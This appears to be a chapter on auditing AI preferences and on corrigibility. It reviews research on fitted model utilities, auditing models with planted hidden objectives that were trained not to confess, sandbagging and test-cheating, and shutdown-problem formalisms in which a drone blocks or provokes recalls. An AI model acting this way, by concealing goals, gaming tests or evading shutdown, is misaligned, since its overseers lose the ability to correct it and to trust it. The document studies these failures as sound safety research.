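Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure the utilities of language models directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented these in pairs to 23 models, which had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, because models sometimes pick whichever option comes first.

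Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the researchers gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a larger gap in utility means a more consistent choice. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit the answers.

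The fit improved as models became larger. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models' ratings of lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes. When asked free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The fitted utilities implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may say it favours no country's people.

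These numbers have the limitations of any utilities inferred from choices. The researchers told models that the options "describe observations about the state of the world", so a choice may partly reflect what a model thinks the observation implies. The scale is also arbitrary. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, in a similar fitted model, exchange rates between goods can be inferred from choices, but not a common factor that multiplies all the weights.

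A more practical question is whether the exchange rates are stable. Earlier checks had found that rephrasing and translation made little difference. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest.

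The shifts were largest in some of the areas an auditor would care about most. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It didn't do this for any region in the news, Reddit or no-task versions. Trhlik and colleagues also argue that a question without a task is itself a context and shouldn't be treated as the model's neutral state.

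Forced choices can also make models look more decided than they are. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness. The models used these answers in 48% to 100% of cases. Rankings based only on their definite answers better matched their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

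Even a stable ranking of outcomes may not motivate a model to act. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models that predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for a high-ranked one only 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

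The models could have done better, since a direct plea for effort produced the preferred work 76.8% of the time. They may not have believed the sponsor's promise, but they did produce worse work when the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful. The fitted utilities therefore describe how a model answers certain questions, and an auditor can't assume they guide its work.

An auditor should measure preferences in choices that resemble the system's actual job. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results and found that preferences inferred from those choices described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. However, a model's judgments may not fit a single utility function. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six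 models how much a described person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function reproduced the answers. This is a problem for any agent that builds its utilities by asking a language model what its user wants.

### Searching for a planted objective

It is hard to check whether an audit found the right objective when nobody knows what the system learned. Researchers can address this by training a model to have a known flaw, then testing whether auditors can find it without being told what it is.

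*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether auditors could discover an objective that a model had learned. The researchers trained the model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The result can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, and four teams are too few to measure the benefit of either.

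In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

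The investigator chatted with each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, since a real auditor would have to work out which guess to believe.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
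| Chat, plus many automatically written prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written beginnings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |

Tools that examined the model's internal activity did less well than the best of these. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two points.

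The investigator often failed to use good evidence. On a model trained to cheat on programming tests, one internal tool detected features related to programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A skilled person might have followed up on those features, so the results depend on this investigator's skill as well as on the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

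### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor with access only to outputs can prove that a system does something by reproducing the behaviour, but proving that it never does something is much harder. One of the AuditBench behaviours was to give researchers at Anthropic, and nobody else, only positive feedback, so an auditor who never claimed to work there would see nothing odd. In the other auditing games that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, access to outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

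"Access to outputs" can also mean several things. The most successful AuditBench tools used only a model's outputs, but they obtained them by making the model continue plain text or write the user's side of a conversation, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Writing the user's side revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic, because the model produced users who said they worked there, as the users in its training conversations had. A regulator negotiating access to a system should therefore ask for this kind of prompting as well as a login.

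Access to a system's internals can reveal information that its outputs don't, but the auditor still has to find out how the system uses that information. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, simple formulas that read a network's internal activity, to predict the utilities they had fitted, and the probes worked better on larger models. This shows that the network contains the information, but a probe could read it equally well if the network never used it to choose. An auditor can test whether the network uses it by altering the activity and seeing whether the choice changes, but this can also mislead. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' activity to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

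Training records show what engineers rewarded and which examples the system saw. They can help an auditor decide where to look and give a reason to dismiss explanations like the perverse double, but they don't show what the system learned. If one motor in ten was faulty on every training flight, the records would fit both the drone that avoids crashes and the one that seeks them. But they would show that the fault rate had never varied, so the auditor would know to test the drone at a fault rate of 0.20.

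None of this provides a number like −500 that an auditor could vary in a sensitivity analysis. Auditors of a learned system can change its circumstances or its internal activity and observe the effects. They can establish that the drone turns back at fault rates of 0.15 and above in every simulated storm they tried. That may be what its supervisor most needs to know, but auditors can't infer from it what utility the drone assigns to a crash.

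### What a model writes about its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is an explanation, and like the explanations of the drone's table, it can be persuasive without accurately describing how the model decided.

Models' reasoning changes with the setting, as their choices do. When Trhlik and colleagues let models reason before choosing, the models settled on an option about halfway through their reasoning if the task was a news article, but only in the last third if it was a video script or there was no task. They hedged most when there was no task. An auditor who read only the reasoning from the no-task setting might conclude that the model was cautious, when it would have settled on an option much earlier for a news article.

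Models' self-reports are also weak evidence, especially if training has affected them. The AuditBench models confessed to their hidden behaviours far less often after being trained not to, but they still had those behaviours. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of values into its instructions, its choices didn't reliably match the ranking better, and for many models the match got worse.

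An auditor can still use written reasoning to decide what to test. Suppose a language model controls the drone and writes that it continued the flight because the motor temperature was normal. The auditor can rerun the same flight in simulation with a high temperature. If the drone still continues, and the new reasoning cites the good weather instead, the temperature probably didn't decide the first flight. If the drone turns back, the stated reason has passed one test, though the auditor would want to repeat the test at other temperatures and in other weather before relying on that reason.

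## Will a system that maximises expected utility accept an override?

An audit can show that a drone makes bad decisions, but a supervisor still has to be able to stop it in flight. Her ability to do so depends partly on the radio link and partly on how the drone's decision procedure treats the possibility of a recall.

The drone's table has only two options, continuing and returning, and doesn't include recalls. If the recall command goes straight to the flight controls, the supervisor can bring the drone home whatever it has calculated, and the table gives the drone no reason to stop her. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in *The shutdown problem* (2024). MuZero doesn't represent the fact that people could turn it off and couldn't prevent them from doing it, so they alone decide whether it shuts down.

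A system that plans many steps ahead may include recalls in its model. Suppose the drone expects 40 points from continuing and 30 from returning, and predicts a 0.2 chance that the supervisor will recall it. Flying normally then scores 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 38. If a detour behind a hill lowers the score by one point but blocks the radio signal, the detour scores 40 − 1 = 39, and a drone that maximises expected utility will take it. The drone avoids the recall only because a recalled drone can't finish the inspection, since its utilities put no value on its own survival.

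### Choosing a utility for shutting down

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with people who are trying to correct it. They study a small part of this, the shutdown problem, in which a system that maximises expected utility has a shutdown button. They want a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The system shuts down if someone presses the button.
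2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goals.

In the model, the system acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the system acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The obvious way to combine them is to use U_S if the programmers press the button and U_N if they don't, but then someone has to decide how much utility the system should get for shutting down.

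For the drone, the equivalent is the utility of obeying a recall. Suppose the drone can give up one point of utility either to prevent recalls or to fly erratically, which alarms the supervisor and raises the chance of a recall from 0.2 to 0.9.

| Utility of obeying a recall | Fly normally | Prevent recalls | Provoke a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38 | **39** | 30.9 |
| 40 | **40** | 39 | 39.9 |
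| 60 | 44 | 39 | **57.9** |

Soares and colleagues prove this in general. If a system can make the button less likely to be pressed by giving up some utility, it will do so when the utility it assigns to shutting down is low enough. If it can make a press more likely in the same way, it will do so when that utility is high enough. The second case could be worse, because the system might deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing the button.

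In the table, 40 works because it equals the drone's expected utility if nobody recalls it. But this expected utility changes during the flight. If the drone becomes certain that its motors are sound, continuing is worth 100 points, 60 more than obeying a recall. It would then have a strong incentive to take the detour.

Engineers could instead penalise the drone for interfering with the recall command. Soares and colleagues think this is the wrong approach, because the system would still benefit from any interference that the penalty didn't cover. They would prefer a system with no incentive to look for ways to interfere.

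### Making the system indifferent

Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the utility of shutting down so that it always matches what the system would otherwise expect. In the three-step model, the combined utility is

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁), if somebody does

where a₁ is the system's first action and the correction f is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

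The first term of f compensates the system for what it loses by shutting down. The second term subtracts what it expects from U_S, so it can't gain by being shut down either. For the drone, obeying a recall is worth 30, and f starts at 40 − 30 = 10. When the drone learns that its motors are sound, f rises to 100 − 30 = 70. A longer flight needs such a correction for every possible history of actions and observations.

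Soares and colleagues prove that a system with this utility function shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up anything, however small, just to make a press more or less likely. Until someone presses the button, it acts exactly as a system with utility function U_N would if that system believed nobody would ever press it.

That belief is why the drone doesn't preserve the button. Suppose it is preparing a small scout to fly ahead, and leaving out the scout's recall receiver would save enough weight to add 0.1 points to the inspection. With the receiver, the drone expects 40 points if there is no recall and, after the correction, the same if there is one. Without the receiver, it expects 40.1 if there is no recall. A recall would leave the scout flying out of control, which we can score at −500, but f would rise to 40.1 + 500 = 540.1, bringing the total back to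 40.1. The drone leaves out the receiver because the correction fully compensates it for a failed recall. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small the gain and however terrible the failed recall.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* includes preserving the switch among the aims of this research, so by its standard the formula is only a partial solution.

The formula can also make the system press its own button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the system gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction gives the system 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues compare this to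 evidential decision theory, which critics fault for "managing the news", and suggest that replacing the conditional reasoning with some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix it. They think the failure to preserve the button will be harder to fix.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests a cruder form of indifference, which compensates the system only once it reaches a state where people can press the button. If avoiding that state would slightly reduce the system's utility, it enters the state and accepts the shutdown. If avoiding the state would slightly increase its utility, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it stays away. People could hardly rely on the button when its effectiveness depends on such a small difference in utility.

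### Learning from interruptions

A system that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions even if nobody included them in its model. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by bringing boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing for those trips, so it has more incentive to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it went out.

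They call a learning system safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it eventually learns to act as well as if it would never be interrupted again. Whether it does can depend on a detail of how it learns. Both Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, estimate the action value Q(s,a) from the reward r and the value of what happens in the next state s′:

Q-learning: r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

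Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action actually taken

Suppose the drone reaches a pylon where continuing is worth 40, but the supervisor forces it to return, which is worth 30. Q-learning uses the 40, the value of the best available action. Sarsa uses the 30 and so learns that flying to that pylon is less valuable. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses an action the system would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

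The proofs require that the button sometimes fail while the system is learning, because constant interruptions could otherwise keep the system from exploring enough. The chance that a press takes effect can rise towards 1 over time, but a supervisor may need the button most in the early flights. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct, and they leave open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible.

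Ignoring future interruptions is a drawback when the system needs to prepare for them. A drone that the supervisor recalls at 2 a.m. every night should be near its base by then. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### When deferring is worth more than acting alone

In the detour example, the drone treated a recall as a random event. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a system with this view of its supervisor never does better by waiting for her decision than by choosing for itself. But a recall may contain information. If the supervisor recalls the drone because she can hear a rattle, the drone should prefer to receive the command.

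In their off-switch game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides whether to let it act. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know what her utility from the action would be. Call this U, and let switching off be worth 0. If the human makes no mistakes, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The gain from deferring to her is

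E[max(U,0)] − max(E[U],0)

The first term is the expected result if she decides, and the second is the highest expected result if the robot decides alone. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

For the drone, returning takes the place of switching off, so U is the gain from continuing instead of returning. It is +70 if the motors are sound and −530 if one is faulty. If the drone decides alone, it continues, with an expected gain of 10. If it defers to a supervisor who always knows the state of the motors, it gains 70 when they are sound and avoids losing 530 when one is faulty, for an expected gain of 63. Deferring is worth 53 points more than deciding alone. This equals the value to an operator of perfect information about the motors, because in this game the supervisor's decision is a form of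 information.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether or not a motor is faulty, the drone's expected score from deferring is

0.90 × (100 − 70e) + 0.10 × (30 − 530e) = 93 − 116e

Continuing without asking scores 40, so deferring is better as long as e is below 53/116, or about 0.46. This limit is generous, but it depends on the probability the drone assigns to a fault.

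| Fault probability the drone assigns | Its choice if it decides alone | Gain from deferring to an error-free supervisor | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Continue | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Continue | 5.3 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | Continue | 26.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | Continue | 53 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | Return | 35 | 0.12 |

A drone that is certain its motors are sound will, by its own estimate, gain nothing by deferring to its supervisor, and lose by deferring to one who sometimes makes mistakes. If the motors are in fact faulty, the supervisor's recall could save the drone, but the drone has no reason to wait for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's utility should defer only if the human never makes a mistake. They warn designers that overconfident systems will be difficult to correct.

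Exaggerating the drone's uncertainty isn't a good solution either. At a fault probability of 0.50, the drone would return home instead of deferring unless the supervisor's error rate was below about 0.12. Deferring gains the most, nearly 62 points, at a fault probability of about 0.117, where continuing and returning score the same.

The type of mistake also matters. If the supervisor needlessly recalls a share r of sound flights and misses a share m of faults, deferring scores 93 − 63r − 53m. Deferring to a supervisor who misses half the faults but never recalls a sound drone still raises the score to 66.5. Deferring to one who catches every fault but recalls nine in ten sound flights lowers it to 36.3, so the drone would do better to ignore her. The game does not establish how often supervisors make these mistakes, which is an empirical question.

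Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot act, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better for her. C is the event that she reverses what the robot would have done. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and her decisions track her interests closely. The second term is the robot's expected loss if her reversals were unrelated to the action's value. In the paper's example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, the first term is small and the second could be large, so the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

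All these calculations assume that the drone loses nothing by waiting. If the drone uses eight points' worth of battery hovering while it waits for an answer, it should ask only when the expected gain from asking is more than eight points.

### Knowing a fact and knowing the utility

The drone's supervisor knows whether the motor is faulty, and the drone's utilities are fixed. In the off-switch game, the human knows her own utility, which the robot is trying to learn. The formula for the gain is the same in both cases, but the two systems behave differently when a supervisor disagrees with the utilities.

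Suppose the supervisor knows no more about the motor than the drone does but rates a crash at −650. By her standards continuing scores 25 and returning scores 30, so she recalls every flight. A drone with a fixed value of −500 for a crash loses 10 points by its own measure each time it defers to her. Such a drone can have a reason to defer about motors, but not about how bad a crash is. Now suppose the drone is instead trying to maximise her utility and assigns equal probability to her rating a crash at −500 or −650. Continuing is then either 10 points better than returning or 5 points worse, an average of 2.5 points better. If she decides, the expected gain over returning is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points. Deferring is therefore worth 2.5 points more than continuing, which gives the drone a small incentive to defer.

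Either incentive can disappear as the drone learns more. With a good enough motor sensor, it could detect everything the supervisor could hear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### Uncertain about the wrong thing

Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty about utilities would make a system correctable. They imagine a system designed to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would accept evidence on that. But it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by turning it off, because it isn't uncertain whether satisfaction is the right goal.

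Carey makes the objection precise with an example of a programming error. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, depending on a number only she knows, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the system's reward function has a plus sign where there should be a minus, in which case the system values the risky action at 2 or 54. A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it values that action above the safe one in both cases. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, since the system has no incentive to obey it.

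The same error in the drone's table would change the value of a crash from −500 to +500. Continuing would then score higher than returning by 70 with sound motors and by 470 with a faulty one. Because U would never be negative, the drone would gain nothing by deferring and would classify every recall as the supervisor's mistake.

In Carey's game, a hard-coded shutdown restores the human's control. She orders the safe action and shuts the system down if it disobeys, for an expected result of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This works like a fixed rule around an optimiser, and it requires only one small piece of code to be correct. But if the faulty system can avoid the states where the shutdown command works, it will, and the expected result is negative again.

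Carey assumes the 10% figure, so the game doesn't show how common such errors are. Still, people install a shutdown button mainly for cases in which something else has gone wrong, and an incentive to defer that depends on a correct reward function may fail in those cases.

### When the system and the supervisor each know something

A drone and its supervisor usually each have information that the other lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that, in this situation, a system may act without asking even when it has the right goal and the human always reasons well.

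In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
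| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks first, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the user follows the same policy and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The user can now infer from being asked that the code is new.

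The system can always defer without loss if the human has all of its information, and it never needs to defer if it has all of the human's. In between, giving the human more information can make the system defer less. In a variation on the example, version 1 of the operating system is either 1.0 or 1.1. If the user can tell only version 1 from version 2, the assistant does best by always asking her. If she can also tell 1.0 from 1.1, it does best by asking about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

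This complicates supervision, because someone who sees the assistant run code without asking can't tell from that alone whether it is cooperating well or pursuing a bad objective. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the system can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is again one of the best policies. This supports having the drone send its sensor readings to the supervisor when it requests a decision. But the proof assumes a perfectly rational human who can use all the readings, and a limited communication channel can make the system defer less often.

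### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

To find out how general the shutdown problem is, Thornley proves three theorems about systems that have preferences but may not maximise expected utility. The first is that, under six conditions, a system that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and a system that prefers it to be pressed will try to get it pressed. Two of the conditions are that the system thinks at least one step ahead and that, if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

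A system could escape this theorem by having no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests that useful systems can rarely do this. Thornley imagines a system that discovers facts and prefers finding more to finding fewer, both in a short run that ends with an early shutdown and in a long one. With anywhere from zero to five facts in each run, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the system can rank any two options or treat them as equal, and its preferences never run in a circle, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the others, at least 30, it has a reason to influence the button.

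The third theorem shows that a patient system, one that will accept less now in return for more later, will in some cases also give up something now to influence the button later. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. Patience is useful in a system that has to plan, so designers can't easily avoid this by making it short-sighted.

Thornley uses the theorems to look for conditions that a safe system could violate. The most promising is completeness, the first of the four conditions behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which requires that the system can compare any two options. A system without complete preferences can have a preferential gap between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one nor ranks them as equal. If the drone is indifferent between a short flight and a long one, adding one photograph to the long flight makes it prefer the long flight. If it has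 a preferential gap instead, the extra photograph may change nothing. The drone could then have firm preferences among flights of the same length but none between flights of different lengths, so it would not prefer a continued flight over one cut short by a recall.

The drone might still take the detour even without preferring it, so designers need a further rule for choosing between options it can't compare. Such a drone could also make a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. With no preference against either swap, it might trade a long flight with an extra photograph for a short flight, then trade the short flight for a long one without the photograph. It could avoid this by remembering what it has already given up. Designers would also have to train a real system to lack these preferences, and the theorems don't cover how to do that.

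Critics question how much such results prove about real systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates Thornley's first theorem and examines whether it supports the much stronger claim that failures to shut systems down would be catastrophic. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses an argument by Turner and colleagues that, for most possible reward functions, the best policy tends to avoid shutdown. It objects that what happens under most reward functions tells us little about how a particular system will behave. This is a good objection when engineers choose the utilities, as they did for the drone, but it has less force when the objective is learned, since nobody then knows which of the possible reward functions the system has.

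### Putting shutdown ahead of everything else

Several recent proposals value shutdown separately instead of adding it to everything else the system values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to prove that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a certain class of decision problems. In these problems, the system can shut itself down or rewire its own reward to a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn. The paper proposes keeping safety rewards separate from the performance reward and giving them priority. The impossibility result doesn't apply directly to a drone that can't rewire its rewards.

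*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends a lexicographic utility, which ranks options first by whether they obey a shutdown command and uses everything else only to break ties. No inspection could then outweigh a recall. This breaks one of the conditions behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, as does the infinite penalty for a second reversal in ACAS X. Soares and colleagues had warned against making a system protect its shutdown behaviour above all else, because it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. A drone that gave absolute priority to receiving recalls might never leave its base, where the signal is strongest. Designers could try to prevent this by giving priority only to obeying commands that have arrived, but the drone could then still fly behind the hill, where a recall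 might not reach it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it will accept changes to that goal. The paper claims that this meets four of the five requirements, with an extension for the fifth, which concerns building other systems. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) goes further and would make being shut down the system's goal. Such a system might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, but the paper argues that this problem can be overcome.

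These remedies may also make a system less useful. Similarly, in the off-switch game, a robot made more uncertain than its evidence justifies has a stronger incentive to wait but produces less value.

Researchers test whether current AI models obey shutdown instructions, as in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They disagree about whether a model that resists is protecting a goal or has misunderstood which instruction takes priority.

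For the drone, a test could separate some of these explanations. An auditor could run simulations in which the detour behind the hill is available and vary how often the supervisor recalls the drone when nothing is wrong. If the drone takes the detour more often as needless recalls become more common, it is probably treating recalls as a loss to avoid. The auditor could then make the recalls track real motor faults. If the drone still takes the detour, either it doesn't detect that recalls now indicate faults or its utility function is one for which that information makes no difference.

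## Do human supervisors know when to override?

The drone in the off-switch game gains by deferring to a supervisor who is wrong less than about 46% of the time. Whether a real supervisor helps depends on which flights she recalls. Her recalls raise the average score only if more than about 11.7% of the recalled drones have a faulty motor, because at that fault rate continuing and returning score the same. If she picks flights at random, 10% of the recalled drones will be faulty, and each recall will lose ten points on average. If she can hear something the sensors miss, and 20% of the drones she recalls are faulty, each recall will gain 50 points on average.

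### What a supervisor needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this only if she has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

Self-control here includes the ability to pay attention. Someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles may find the work so uneventful that her mind wanders, however hard she tries to focus. Fitting intentions matter because a supervisor can also use an override to do harm. For example, a racist overseeing a university admissions system could lower the rank of applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly.

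Supervisors can meet the conditions to different degrees, and listing the conditions doesn't establish how many supervisors meet them. Sterz and colleagues also list factors that help, such as training on deliberate errors, and factors that hinder, such as time pressure and conflicting duties. Having to answer for one's decisions can help or hinder. A supervisor who expects to justify her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she has to file a report after every override, she may let a bad decision stand because she doubts she could defend changing it.

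### How much the machine asks

The supervisor's power and knowledge depend on when the machine involves her. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from the theory of computation to distinguish three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the person can do | For the drone's supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine proceed or halt it | She can cancel the flight |
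| Endpoint action | Make one choice, which becomes the result | She picks from a final list of options |
| Involved interaction | Answer several questions that affect the result | She reports how the motor sounds, the drone recalculates, and it asks her something else |

They generally favour involved interaction, because each question gives the person some idea of what the machine is doing. But they say it comes with an "unavoidable" trade-off, because the more often person and machine exchange information, the harder it is to tell whose contribution led to a bad result. If the person only approves or halts the machine, her part is clear, but she may be approving something she can't understand.

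One of their own examples suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. A route planner could ask a driver 20 yes-or-no questions, or list the route for every possible set of answers and ask the driver to pick one. Both methods can produce the same route, but the list would have over a million entries, so only the questions are practical. If the planner records the answers, an investigator can change one, run the program again and see whether the route changes. The questions then make the decision easier to explain without hiding who affected it.

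The same test works on the drone's table. Changing the fault probability to 0.11 and the crash utility to −550 makes the drone return, but neither change does so alone. If a mechanic made one change and a safety officer the other, they share responsibility for the decision, and the test shows how.

The trade-off is more convincing for systems that choose each question in light of the last answer. Changing an early answer may then lead to a question nobody answered, so the investigator can't complete the rerun. Chiodo and colleagues may also overstate how clear responsibility is in the simpler arrangements. The person who approved an opaque result is easy to name, but on Sterz and colleagues' account she isn't morally responsible for it if she lacked the knowledge to judge it.

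### Watching a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when the machine is reliable, since it is then rational to focus on something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

Chiodo and colleagues describe a case from March 2018, when an Uber test car became the first self-driving car on record to kill a pedestrian. A driver sat with hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake, ready to take over, but had not needed to for 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact, about the length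 of a human reaction time. The driver had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without any warning, so inattention mattered. But Uber had designed a job that few people could do well for long, and the warning came too late to compensate for the driver's inattention.

People may also follow a machine for reasons other than inattention. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations from an algorithm in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone against advice may expect more blame if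 the release goes badly.

A recommendation can keep its influence after officials change what it is based on. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool for immigration detention that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers then became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain people, and their supervisors became more likely to reverse the releases officers approved.

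### Are people and machines better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that found no significant benefit from explanations, also examined whether people and AI systems perform better together than apart. Its 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, each measured the performance of people alone, the AI system alone, and the two combined.

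On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This shortfall was slightly larger, 0.27, when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, as a supervisor usually does.

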